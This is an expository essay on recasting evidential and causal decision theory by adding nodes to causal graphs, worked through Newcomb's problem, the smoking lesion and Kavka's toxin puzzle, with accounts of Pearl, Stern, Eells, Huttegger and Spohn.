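# Recasting one decision theory as another by adding nodes to a causal graph and moving the decision node

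## Newcomb's problem as a causal graph

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her choice. Most decision theories recommend the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The theories differ in which probability they use. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that an outcome would occur if the agent took the option. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome given the evidence that she has taken the option. The two usually recommend the same option, but they differ when an act is a sign of something good that it does not help cause.

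Philosophers have argued over such cases since the late 1960s, mostly about which theory is right. But adding a variable to the problem's causal graph, and placing the agent's choice there instead of at her physical act, can make the causal formula give the evidential theory's advice. Recasting here means modelling a decision problem with a changed causal graph so that one decision theory gives the recommendations of another. Newcomb's problem can illustrate this with four variables and some arithmetic.

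### The problem

Robert Nozick introduced the problem to philosophy in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed which she will do. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor guessed that she would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor guessed that she would take both. The predictor has since left, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

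| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more than taking one. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one option does better whatever the state of the world. But among people who have played, almost all who took one box left with $1 million, and almost all who took both left with $1,000.

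The 99% accuracy has to hold for both kinds of player, so that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. The accuracy doesn't need to be this high, because with these sums of money one-boxers get more on average whenever it is above 50.05%.

### Observing and intervening

A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what. Its nodes are variables, each with a range of possible values. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, and X is then called a parent of Y. The descendants of X are the variables that can be reached from X by following the arrows. No chain of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself.

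Such a graph also fixes how the probabilities hang together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the rule, which treats the joint distribution (the probability of every combination of values) as a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × P(x₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Here P(y | x) is the conditional probability of y given x, which equals P(x and y) divided by P(x). A variable without parents contributes its plain probability. The rule can fail if the graph leaves out something that causes two of its variables.

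The textbook chapter *Intervention* uses the example of ice-cream sales and drownings, which both rise in hot weather. Temperature T is a common cause of sales S and drownings D, so the arrows are T → S and T → D, and the joint distribution is P(T) × P(S | T) × P(D | T). Sales and drownings are correlated although neither causes the other. The correlation disappears among days of equal temperature, because P(D | S, T) = P(D | T). In the usual terminology, temperature screens off drownings from sales.

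Conditioning and intervening are two ways of supposing that sales are low. Someone who reads in the paper that sales were low conditions on that fact and can infer that the day was probably cool and that fewer people drowned. This gives P(D | S = low). If the council bans the ice-cream vans, it intervenes on sales. The ban lowers sales, but it is not evidence about the weather and does not prevent drownings, so P(D | do(S = low)) equals P(D) in this graph.

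In the formula, an intervention do(X = x) deletes the factor that gives the probability of X from its parents, and replaces X with x in the remaining factors. In the graph, it erases the arrows into X and leaves every other arrow alone. Judea Pearl, who introduced the do notation, calls this a "mini-surgery", and his *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* describes it as removing the mechanism that ordinarily sets the variable and putting a fixed value in its place. A randomised drug trial aims for the same effect by having a coin flip, rather than the patient's education or insurance, decide who gets the drug.

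With A for the act and U for the agent's utility, which can stand in dollars here, the two theories become two formulas:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | A = a]

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(A = a)]

E is the probability-weighted average. Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas also condition on what the agent has observed, but in Newcomb's problem she sees no evidence about what is in the opaque box before she chooses. The evidential formula comes from Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book, *The Logic of Decision*. Causal decision theorists worked for years without graphs. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock credits Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour with applying graphical methods to decision problems in 1994 and concluding that CDT is best understood through interventions.

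Pearl thinks it is plainly wrong to choose an act by conditioning on it. In one of his examples, a patient who reasoned this way would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less probable. Jeffrey saw the difficulty too, and in *Decision* he describes Newcomb problems as those in which acts are "mere symptoms of conditions you would promote or prevent if you could".

### Two answers from one graph

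In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) start their graph of Newcomb's problem with the decision, the prediction and the utility. They find that no causal arrow fits between the decision and the prediction. The decision comes too late to cause the prediction, and the prediction does not cause the decision, since secretly altering it would not change the agent's choice. To explain why the two are still correlated, they add a variable for the agent's predisposition to take one box or two.

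That variable, N, causally influences both the act A and the prediction. The prediction determines whether the million is in the box, so a single variable M, with values full and empty, can represent both the prediction and the box's contents.

```
          N   disposition (one or two)
         / \
        v   v
  act  A     M   prediction, hence the million
        \   /
         v v
          U   dollars
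```

The joint distribution has four factors:

P(N, A, M, U) = P(N) × P(A | N) × P(M | N) × P(U | A, M)

Let the act always follow the disposition, so that A = N, and let the predictor err only in reading N. Then P(M = full | N = one) = 0.99 and P(M = full | N = two) = 0.01. The last factor is the payoff table. The agent is disposed to take one box with probability q, which for now can be any value strictly between 0 and 1.

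An evidential agent conditions on A. From A = one she infers that N = one, and therefore that the box is full with probability 0.99. She reasons backwards along the arrow from N to A, then forwards along the arrow from N to M.

E[U | A = one] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

E[U | A = two] = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box, and q drops out of the sum. The value of q matters only at the extremes. If the agent is already certain that she will take both boxes, then P(A = one) is zero and conditioning on it is undefined, as Yudkowsky and Soares note.

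A causal agent intervenes on A, which deletes the factor P(A | N). What remains is P(N) × P(M | N) × P(U | a, M), and the probability that the box is full no longer varies with the act. Write m for it:

m = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q

E[U | do(A = one)] = $1,000,000 × m

E[U | do(A = two)] = $1,000,000 × m + $1,000

If the agent thinks her two possible dispositions are equally likely, the expected payoffs are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. If she is nearly sure that she is a one-boxer, they are close to $990,000 and $991,000. The gap is $1,000 for every value of m, which is the dominance argument in graph notation.

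Since A always equals N in this model, an agent who is disposed to take one box but takes two has probability zero, yet the intervention do(A = two) includes her case. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, notes that the predictor's fallibility might come from imperfect access to the disposition, or from a disposition that does not fully determine the act. If imperfect access fully explains the errors, the act has no independent source of variation, and nothing in the model could serve as the outside influence that sets A. Schwarz objects that "intervention" is a technical term, and that an ordinary choice need not be an intervention. He does not conclude that the agent lacks a real choice, since robots face decisions too, and hardly anyone credits them with a will that stands outside causation. Even if random muscle twitches sometimes make the agent's act differ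 from her disposition, the twitches would count as interventions in the technical sense, and she has no control over them.

CDT can still recommend two-boxing without the do operator. Schwarz uses an older form of the theory, due to David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, which lists the hypotheses about what lies outside the agent's influence, works out how each act would fare under each hypothesis, and weights the results by how probable the hypotheses are before she acts. Here the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more under either hypothesis, so it yields $1,000 more on average. The causal verdict therefore depends on treating the contents of the box as fixed when the agent weighs her acts, and the surgery on A is one convenient way to represent this.

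### Moving the decision to N

Moving the decision node from A to N changes where the agent's choice enters the graph, but leaves the graph and every number in it the same. The intervention do(N = n) deletes the factor P(N) and leaves P(A | n) × P(M | n) × P(U | A, M). The arrows out of N remain, so the intervention can affect both the act and the prediction.

E[U | do(N = one)] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

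E[U | do(N = two)] = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

These figures match EDT's exactly, but they come from a causal calculation. The disposition influences the prediction in this graph, and the calculation counts that influence like any other. It does not condition on an act or treat a symptom as a cause.

The match is exact for two reasons. N has no parents, so there are no arrows into it to erase, and intervening on it gives the same result as conditioning on it. A is a perfect copy of N, so learning N gives the same information as learning A. If either condition fails, the figures may differ. The causal version has one small advantage, since do(N = one) still makes sense for an agent who is certain that she will take both boxes.

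The calculation's relevance depends on whether the agent chooses N. According to the causal theorist's argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because that disposition will cause the prediction. Once she is standing in front of the boxes, it is too late to cultivate the disposition, and taking both boxes is still the better act, even if a perfectly prepared agent would not do it. On this view, $990,000 and $11,000 are the right figures for an earlier decision, which she may never have faced, and the figures under do(A) are the right ones for the decision she faces now.

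*Intervention* describes the opposing view as a principle of the unity of rationality, which holds that it is rational to do something if and only if it is also rational to plan to do it and to have the character that leads to such plans. Anyone who accepts the principle must give the same advice at A as at N, and because of the million, that advice is to take one box. Someone who rejects it can say that it pays to be a one-boxer and then, at the last moment, to take both. That combination never occurs in the graph above, which is awkward for its defenders but doesn't refute them, because the causal theorist compares acts while holding the past fixed and does not claim that one-boxers will in fact take two boxes.

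A middle position is that choosing itself fixes N. The decision would then be an event that causes both the act and, through the predictor's insight, the prediction, and the disposition would not be a long-standing character trait. Wolfgang Spohn has argued for one-boxing within causal decision theory along roughly these lines.

### Three changes to the graph

The example ran together two changes that are worth keeping apart, and recastings sometimes use another.

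The first step is to add the node N to the graph. If the decision stays at A, the causal agent still takes two boxes, as she does without N. But N explains the correlation and provides a place to move the decision.

Moving the decision is what changed the recommendation. The graph and the probabilities stayed as they were.

Changing an arrow can produce the same reversal while the decision stays at A. If we remove N again and draw an arrow from A to M, with P(M = full | A = one) = 0.99 and P(M = full | A = two) = 0.01, then do(A) affects the contents of the box, and the causal formula again gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Reversing the arrow between N and A, so that the act determines the disposition, has the same effect. If the arrows represent physical causes, both graphs contradict the story, because the predictor left before the agent acted. MacDermott and colleagues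 do draw an arrow from the decision to the prediction in their simplest graph, but they mark it as non-causal, recording only an association. A theorist who wants to intervene across such an arrow has to say what other kind of dependence it represents.

| Arrows among N, A and M | Operation | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N → A, N → M | condition on A | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| N → A, N → M | do(A) | $1,000,000 × m | $1,000,000 × m + $1,000 |
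| N → A, N → M | do(N) | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| A → M, without N | do(A) | $990,000 | $11,000 |

### The smoking lesion

The standard contrast case, the smoking lesion problem, has a causal graph of the same shape, but most people's intuitions about it go the other way. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit it to Skyrms, describe an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, and she can neither detect the lesion nor do anything about it. Under plain EDT she should refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under CDT she should smoke, because her choice has no effect on whether she has it.

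The smoking lesion problem has the same graph, with the lesion in place of N, smoking in place of two-boxing, and escaping cancer in place of the million. The story leaves open how closely smoking tracks the lesion. If we assume that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, refraining has an evidential value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and smoking has an evidential value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Under an intervention on the act, smoking is $1,000 better. If we move the decision node up to the lesion, the causal formula gives a much higher value to being without the lesion, and so to being among the people who refrain. No one would take that as a reason not to smoke, because no one decides whether to have a lesion.

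The lesion case has the same arrows and numbers as Newcomb's problem. If placing the decision at a disposition is legitimate but placing it at a lesion is absurd, the difference must come from what the upstream node represents, which can't be determined from the graph alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. A causal agent will accept a binding commitment to take one box if it starts before the predictor makes her prediction, because the commitment changes what the prediction is based on. The agent will refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, even if it starts before the cancer spreads, because the commitment does not affect the lesion. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, builds on this asymmetry by having the agent choose the output of her decision procedure, since a good prediction of her depends on that output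 and a lesion does not.

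## Adding a node so that conditioning gives the causal theory's advice

Moving the decision up to the disposition makes the causal formula advise one-boxing. Philosophers had earlier tried to make EDT advise two-boxing while keeping its rule of conditioning on one's choice. Adding a node can do this, whether the node represents an outside influence on the act or what the agent knows about her own motives.

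### An intervention as a variable

So far we have treated an intervention as an operation on the graph, but Pearl showed that it can also be represented as a variable in the graph. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) describes his construction, in which each variable has an extra parent. This parent either is idle, leaving the variable to follow its usual causes, or sets the variable to a particular value regardless of those causes.

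In Newcomb's problem only the act needs an extra parent. Call it F, with the values idle, one and two.

```
    F       N   disposition
     \     / \
      v   v   v
        A       M   prediction, hence the million
         \     /
          v   v
            U   dollars
```

Write P′ for probabilities in the enlarged graph. The joint distribution gains a factor for F, and the factor for the act now depends on F as well as on N:

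P′(F, N, A, M, U) = P′(F) × P(N) × P′(A | N, F) × P(M | N) × P(U | A, M)

If F is idle, P′(A | N, F) is the old P(A | N). If F = a, the agent does a with probability 1, whatever her disposition. Conditioning on F = a divides the whole product by P′(F = a), which cancels the first factor. The factor for the act becomes 1 for a and 0 for the alternative. This leaves

P′(N, M, U | F = a) = P(N) × P(M | N) × P(U | a, M)

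This is the same product that do(A = a) left behind when it deleted P(A | N). So for any outcome y,

P′(y | F = a) = P(y | do(A = a))

The result depends on F having no parents and no arrow to anything except A. F and N are then independent, so the agent learns nothing about her disposition or the box from F = one, although she would learn something about them from A = one alone.

Pearl also gives a formula that uses only the original probabilities. It divides the joint probability by the probability of the act given its past, which here gives P(N, a, M, U) / P(a | N). But if the act always follows the disposition, this ratio is zero over zero for a one-boxer who takes two boxes. Adding F avoids this by stipulating what would happen in that case, which the original probabilities rule out.

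An evidential agent who conditions on F instead of A gets the causal figures:

| Value of F | Expected payoff | If q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| one | $10,000 + $980,000 × q | $500,000 |
| two | $11,000 + $980,000 × q | $501,000 |
| idle | $11,000 + $979,000 × q | $500,500 |

In the idle row, the agent lets the disposition determine the act, an option that the original problem didn't have. This option is never better than setting the act to two boxes. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, welcomes the extra option, arguing that people can often choose whether to interfere with the status quo as well as how.

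It can be hard to tell whether a real action qualifies as a value of F. Heckerman and Shachter's example is making someone wealthy by giving him a large sum he knows is stolen. If he doesn't care where the money came from, the gift affects his happiness only through his wealth. If he does care, it also affects his happiness directly, so it isn't a clean intervention on wealth. We need some causal knowledge to tell which is the case.

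For this reason Heckerman and Shachter define causes in terms of decisions. Roughly, a decision causes whatever might turn out differently if the person chose differently. They relate Pearl's graphs to a restricted type of decision diagram, which they call canonical form. On their definition, whether one variable causes another can depend on which decisions are available. In Newcomb's problem, it would depend on whether the agent could still choose her disposition.

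Statisticians use a similar node to relate medical records to treatment choices. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, calls it a regime indicator. It distinguishes patients who took or went without a drug in the ordinary way from patients whom someone assigned to do so. If the outcome is independent of the regime once we know the treatment, the ordinary records can guide the assignment. Newcomb's problem violates this condition, because the box is full 99% of the time among people who take one box in the ordinary way, but with probability m = 0.01 + 0.98q among people whom F causes to take one box.

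Dawid attaches indicators only to variables on which an intervention would make sense, whereas Pearl allows one at every node. Dawid also gives the indicator no probability distribution, because the decision-maker sets it. In *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) describe it as an index that picks out one distribution from a set. On this approach it makes no sense to ask how probable it is that an act is an intervention, but the philosophical dispute can be framed so that its resolution depends on that probability.

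### One rule and two views of choice

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Meek and Glymour argued that evidential and causal theorists can both maximise expected utility by conditioning, and that they differ over which event to condition on. The evidential theorist conditions on A = one, while the causal theorist conditions on F = one because she thinks that deciding is a way of intervening. In a passage that Stern quotes, Meek and Glymour say that "nothing but an ordinary calculation of the maximum expected utility is required".

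If this is right, an agent facing the boxes should ask how her decisions come about. She should take both boxes if her decision comes from outside the causes that the predictor studied, and only one if those causes produce it. Stern adds that the causal facts in the original graph can't by themselves settle which case she is in. To derive two-boxing from the shared rule, we also need the claim that someone who makes a genuine choice must regard herself as intervening.

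Not every causal theorist needs that claim. Lewis and Skyrms's version of CDT recommends taking both boxes even to someone who is sure that her disposition determines what she will do, while EDT recommends taking one. Their advice differs even though the causal facts are the same, so Meek and Glymour's reading fits causal theorists like Pearl better than it fits Lewis.

Stern also finds a gap in the shared rule itself. An agent may be certain that she is intervening and yet be unsure about the chances of the variables in her graph. Suppose she gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, F takes the value one with chance 0.2 and the box is full with chance 0.2. On the second, both chances are 0.8. F and M are independent on each hypothesis. (F is never idle here.) But F = one is evidence for the second hypothesis, and so evidence that the box is full:

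P′(M = full | F = one) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

P′(M = full | F = two) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Conditioning on F now values one-boxing at $680,000 and two-boxing at $321,000. The agent's uncertainty correlates F with M, as a common cause would, so conditioning on the added node no longer gives the causal theory's advice. James Joyce suggested to Stern that such an agent might not face a genuine decision. Stern replies that the agent is sure nothing in the model determines her choice, which seems to be all the freedom a decision requires. To fix the problem, he averages over the hypotheses using their unconditional probabilities, as Lewis does, which values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000.

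### When the agent is unsure whether she is intervening

Most people have no firm view on whether their decisions are interventions in this sense. Let λ be the agent's credence that her act is one, and assume that λ is the same whichever act she performs. She conditions on the act, since she doesn't know what produced it:

P′(M = full | A = one) = λ × m + (1 − λ) × 0.99

P′(M = full | A = two) = λ × m + (1 − λ) × 0.01

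When we subtract, m drops out and the difference is (1 − λ) × 0.98. Taking both boxes is better only if this difference, multiplied by $1,000,000, is less than the $1,000 in the transparent box. That requires

1 − λ < 1/980, so λ > 979/980, or about 99.9%

If an agent thinks she is as likely to be intervening as not, and sets q at 0.5, she expects $745,000 from taking one box and $256,000 from taking two.

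This threshold is the 50.05% accuracy threshold in another form. The 99% in this calculation is the predictor's accuracy with people who do not intervene. Interventions lower its overall accuracy because the predictor can only guess at them. If q is 0.5, an agent with λ at 979/980 thinks the predictor is right about people like her 50.05% of the time. Conditioning therefore tells an agent to take both boxes only if she thinks the predictor is little better than chance.

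Stern considers a rule of this kind, which averages the interventionist and evidential values of each act. For a predictor with 95% accuracy, he puts the threshold at 899/900. He also describes several situations that would bear on λ:

- The predictor is perfect, in every possible case and not just in the cases so far. Then nothing outside the graph can make the act depart from the prediction, so the agent should be certain that she is not intervening.
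- The predictor is right 95% of the time, and the errors are a matter of irreducible chance. Again the agent has no way to make herself an exception.
- The predictor errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. Something outside the graph explains the errors, but the agent's decision has nothing to do with it.
- Ten of a hundred players have a will that stands outside ordinary causes, without knowing it, and they account for all the errors. Each player should then put λ at 10%.

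In the last case the predictor is right about all ninety ordinary players and about half of the ten exceptions, which gives the 95%. All four cases favour taking one box.

Stern borrows a reply from the philosopher Michael Dummett to the objection that someone who can't intervene has no decision to make. The agent doesn't know what she will do, but she knows that she will do whatever she decides. Learning that a psychologist has already worked out her choice may depress her, but it won't help her decide what to choose. I think Stern's weaker point is harder to reject. Even people who disagree with Dummett can accept that an agent who is fairly confident of intervening has something to decide, and her remaining doubt affects how likely the outcomes are.

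The averaging rule has a flaw, which Stern brings out with the case of Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a Halloween costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue. An obsession with Halloween causes both yellowish skin and being shunned at school. Moriah knows that her intention has nothing to do with her iron levels, but she suspects that it might come from an obsession. To the extent that she may not be intervening, the averaging rule conditions on having yellowish skin, and so it treats the dye as a sign of fatigue to come. Stern's own rule conditions on the intention I instead:

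U(a) = Σ P(K) × V(I = a, K)

The sum runs over hypotheses K about the causal graph and its chances, and V is the value the agent expects if K is true and she intends a. The intention has parents on only some hypotheses. On every hypothesis that Moriah takes seriously, the intention is independent of iron, so fatigue drops out of her calculation but the risk of being shunned remains. In Newcomb's problem the rule gives the same figures as before. λ doesn't have to be the same for both acts, because the rule uses the probability each hypothesis had before the choice.

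In a case by Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and she believes that only a psychopath would press it. She wants psychopaths dead, but not if she is one of them. If she treats pressing as an intervention and thinks she is probably not a psychopath, she should press. On Stern's rule, she is certain that she is not intervening, and she refrains, which is a popular answer to the case.

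The smoking lesion is a harder case for Stern. With the numbers used earlier, an agent who is 99% sure that the lesion does not influence her decision still loses 0.01 × $980,000 = $9,800 in expectation by smoking, and gains only $1,000. Stern accepts that she should refrain, though nearly everyone's intuition is that she should smoke, and he suggests that people may be primed to think of decisions as interventions. A reader who finds his verdict absurd has a reason to reject conditioning altogether, since the extra node changes the advice only for agents who are almost certain that they are intervening.

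### Knowing one's own motives

The philosopher Ellery Eells found a way to recommend two-boxing that needs no outside influence. It leaves the decision node at the act and adds a node for something the agent already knows. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, introduces the idea with a tickle in the little finger that occurs exactly when the million is in the box. Once the agent has checked for the tickle, her act gives her no further evidence about the box, so she may as well take the extra $1,000.

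Real agents have no such tickle, but Eells argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that a rational agent's own beliefs and desires can serve as a substitute. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person act only by causing beliefs and desires that make the act seem best to her. He also assumed that she believes this about herself and knows what her beliefs and desires are. Philosophers call the argument the tickle defence, though Eells preferred "metatickle".

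Let T stand for these beliefs and desires. The arrow from N to A gives way to a chain, N → T → A, and the arrow N → M stays:

P(N, T, A, M, U) = P(N) × P(T | N) × P(A | T) × P(M | N) × P(U | A, M)

The agent knows that T = t. If she also conditions on an act a, the factor P(a | t) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and cancels:

P(M = full | a, t) = P(M = full | t)

If this probability is mₜ, one box is worth $1,000,000 × mₜ, and two boxes are worth $1,000 more. The evidential agent takes both boxes for the same reason as the causal agent, because the probability of the million is the same whichever choice the agent makes. This is how Eells could defend taking both boxes as an evidential theorist. Spohn, a causal theorist, defends taking only one.

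The cancellation requires every influence of N on the act to pass through T. If some influence bypasses T, a gap g may remain between P(M = full | one, t) and P(M = full | two, t). One-boxing is better whenever g × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, so a gap of more than a tenth of a percentage point makes the defence fail. With these payoffs, the defence therefore requires an agent to know her motives very well.

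Lewis thought this was too much to ask. He granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he wanted a decision theory that could also guide people who are only partly rational. Such people may act on something other than their beliefs and desires, or be unable to tell how strong those are. Huttegger answers that causal decision theory is also demanding, since it requires agents to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. He thinks we should compare the best version of each theory and consider separately how well people can follow it. Following Robert Stalnaker, he adds that access to one's beliefs need not be conscious, and that it is unclear how anyone could act on beliefs she had no access to.

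This is a fair defence of idealisation, but it doesn't fully answer Lewis's point. Even with poor self-knowledge, a causal agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and an evidential agent takes one.

A different difficulty arises if T fully determines the act, because an agent who knows T then gives one of her options probability zero and can't condition on it. We can avoid this by letting each act keep a small probability ε, provided that T still screens off the act. P(M = full | a, t) then equals mₜ for every positive ε, and we can use the same value in the limit. Huttegger handles zero probabilities in his own model similarly, by requiring continuity with nearby cases. Whether T still screens off the act depends on why the agent sometimes departs from the act T favors. Random slips carry no information about the box. But if she departs from it when her underlying disposition overrides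 her conscious motives, taking two boxes could be strong evidence of an empty box, however small ε is.

Bas van Fraassen devised a version of Newcomb's problem as an objection to the tickle defence. As Stern describes it in a note, the predictor foresees both what the agent will decide and whether she will succeed in carrying it out. Knowing her motives, or even her decision, then doesn't screen off the act from the prediction. Eells and Joyce both replied that this is not a genuine decision problem. That reply comes close to claiming that a genuine choice must be an intervention, an assumption the tickle defence was not supposed to need.

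### How deliberation changes the correlation

Eells's argument leaves open which beliefs and desires the agent is supposed to know, since they may change while she thinks. Jeffrey's version of the defence uses the ones she has at the end of deliberation. Skyrms asked whether an evidential agent who starts out undecided would ever reach that point.

In his model, the agent has a probability p that she will take both boxes. She raises p while two-boxing has the higher evidential value and lowers it while one-boxing does. The gap g is widest when she is undecided and shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act. Suppose, for example, that g = 3.92 × p × (1 − p), which makes the gap 0.98 when p is 0.5. An undecided agent then lowers p, because one-boxing has the higher value. The gap shrinks as p falls, and at p ≈ 0.00026 it reaches 0.001, where the two acts have equal value. If p falls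 further, two-boxing has the higher value and she raises p again. She therefore stabilizes at about 99.97% sure that she will take one box, and never becomes certain. Only an agent who starts almost certain that she will take both boxes becomes fully certain of it.

Eells responded by adding an urgency to act, so that the agent avoids indecision as time runs out. Huttegger objects that this goes beyond the agent's preferences and her decision rule, and in effect creates a new theory. He keeps Skyrms's rule for revising p but changes the assumption about the gap. In his model, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation, however certain the agent is about her act, and once equal they stay equal. He reasons that she keeps learning about her own inclinations even when her options are tied.

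This removes the resting point. An agent may at first lean towards taking one box, but the gap keeps closing. Once it falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher value, and p climbs to 1. Huttegger shows that this holds for a broad class of deliberative processes and doesn't depend on exact rates. The agent's final belief about the opaque box depends on further assumptions. On one plausible version, she becomes certain that she will take both boxes and that the opaque box is empty.

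The crucial assumption is that the gap closes, but Huttegger doesn't claim that it always does. Deliberation may repeat itself without producing new information. The agent may also believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by reflection, which seems quite reasonable given how Newcomb's problem describes the predictor. Her final beliefs and desires then fail to screen off her act, and if the remaining gap is large enough, she takes one box.

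Huttegger says that an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. The two theories agree about Newcomb's problem for agents who expect to act with integrity, and can conflict only for agents who expect hidden factors to influence their choices. He compares this with Frank Ramsey's thesis that an agent's present choice is never evidence for her about the past. Ramsey's thesis would make the theories agree in every such case, whereas Huttegger claims agreement only for agents who expect to act with integrity.

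Hidden influences are awkward for the causal theorist too. She still takes both boxes, but she can't explain her choice entirely by her beliefs and desires. Huttegger remarks that she may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

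## Spohn's one-boxing causal theory: the decision as a common cause

In Eells's defence of two-boxing, a hidden cause affects the prediction and, through the agent's beliefs and desires, her act. Spohn drops the hidden cause in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012). If the predictor responds to the agent's decision itself, the decision is a common cause of the act and the prediction, and a causal theorist can recommend taking one box.

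Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976. He changed his mind because of the old taunt that two-boxers, if they are so smart, ought to be rich. Lewis had answered that rational people can't help it if someone rewards irrationality in advance, but Spohn came to find this answer self-pitying. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) gives an earlier and longer version of the argument, in which an agent faces the boxes once a day for a hundred days. On the standard causal view, she will take both boxes on the last day whatever has happened before, so a predictor who understands her will leave the opaque box empty that day. Nothing she does on day 99 can change this, so she takes both boxes then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. She collects $100,000 in all, when she might have had $100 million.

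### The toxin puzzle

Spohn starts with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, which he thinks makes his point more easily than Newcomb's problem. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours, with no after-effects. A brain scanner called a cerebroscope will check for the intention at midnight, and the payment depends only on its reading. She would gladly be ill for $10,000. But by noon tomorrow the reading will be in the past, and she will have no reason to drink. She can foresee this, so it seems she can't sincerely form the intention tonight.

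Let A be the act of drinking or not drinking, F how she feels afterwards, C the reading and R the reward. An ordinary graph of the puzzle has the arrows A → F and C → R, and no arrow connects the two pairs. Suppose she would pay $1,000 to avoid the sickness, and let c be the probability of a positive reading. Drinking is worth $10,000 × c − $1,000 and abstaining is worth $10,000 × c. Abstaining is therefore $1,000 better for every c, just as two-boxing was $1,000 better for every m.

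This graph leaves out the intention, so Spohn adds a variable for it. Each value of the variable is a whole state of mind, made up of beliefs, desires and the decision they lead to. This is the variable T from Eells's argument. Spohn calls T a decision node, and he complains that most writers use that name for the act, which makes it easy to overlook that a decision can come hours before the act. Where T belongs in the graph depends on when the agent makes up her mind.

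```
   LATE DECISION                    EARLY DECISION

   T  noon     C  midnight             T  before midnight
   |           |                      / \
   v           v                     v   v
   A  drink    R  reward      drink A     C  midnight
   |                                |     |
   v                                v     v
   F  sickness               sickness F   R  reward
```

If she decides at noon, her decision can't affect the reading, so she should abstain. But a decision made before midnight causes both the reading and the act. With a reliable scanner, deciding to drink is worth $10,000 − $1,000 = $9,000 and deciding not to drink is worth nothing. So she should decide to drink, and at noon she should drink without reconsidering.

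For Spohn, an early decision includes the intention not to reopen the question, so an agent who leaves herself even a slight chance of reconsidering hasn't decided. He knows that people change their minds after sincere decisions, and gives the example of a woman who firmly promises to marry and two weeks later firmly refuses. But his graphs represent the agent's own view at the moment of deciding, and an agent who then expects to decide again about the same glass must admit that she hasn't decided yet.

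In the 2003 paper, Spohn adds that the agent can choose when to decide, and should decide at whichever time has the higher expected utility. The philosopher Edward McClennen distinguishes sophisticated choosers, who predict what they will want later and plan around it, from resolute choosers, who settle their present and future acts together and then carry them out. Spohn can represent both with one kind of model by moving T. The agent needs more resolve in some cases than in others. Ulysses would have needed superhuman resolve to sail past the Sirens unbound, and drinking the toxin takes some courage. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem requires hardly any resolve, since it isn't unpleasant.

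### Four graphs of Newcomb's problem

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. Two of his four graphs leave out the decision, and the other two, marked with an asterisk, include it. In the letters used so far, A is the act, M is the prediction, which determines whether the million is there, and U is the payoff. All four graphs have the arrows A → U and M → U but differ in their other arrows.

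| Graph | Other arrows | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| NP1 | none | two boxes |
| NP2 | A → M | one box |
| NP1* | N → T → A, N → M | two boxes |
| NP2* | T → A, T → M | one box |

NP1 is the standard causal picture, in which nothing links the act to the prediction. In NP2 the act influences the prediction. Everyone would take one box if that were so, but the arrow seems to run backwards in time, and Spohn agrees that backward causation here would be absurd.

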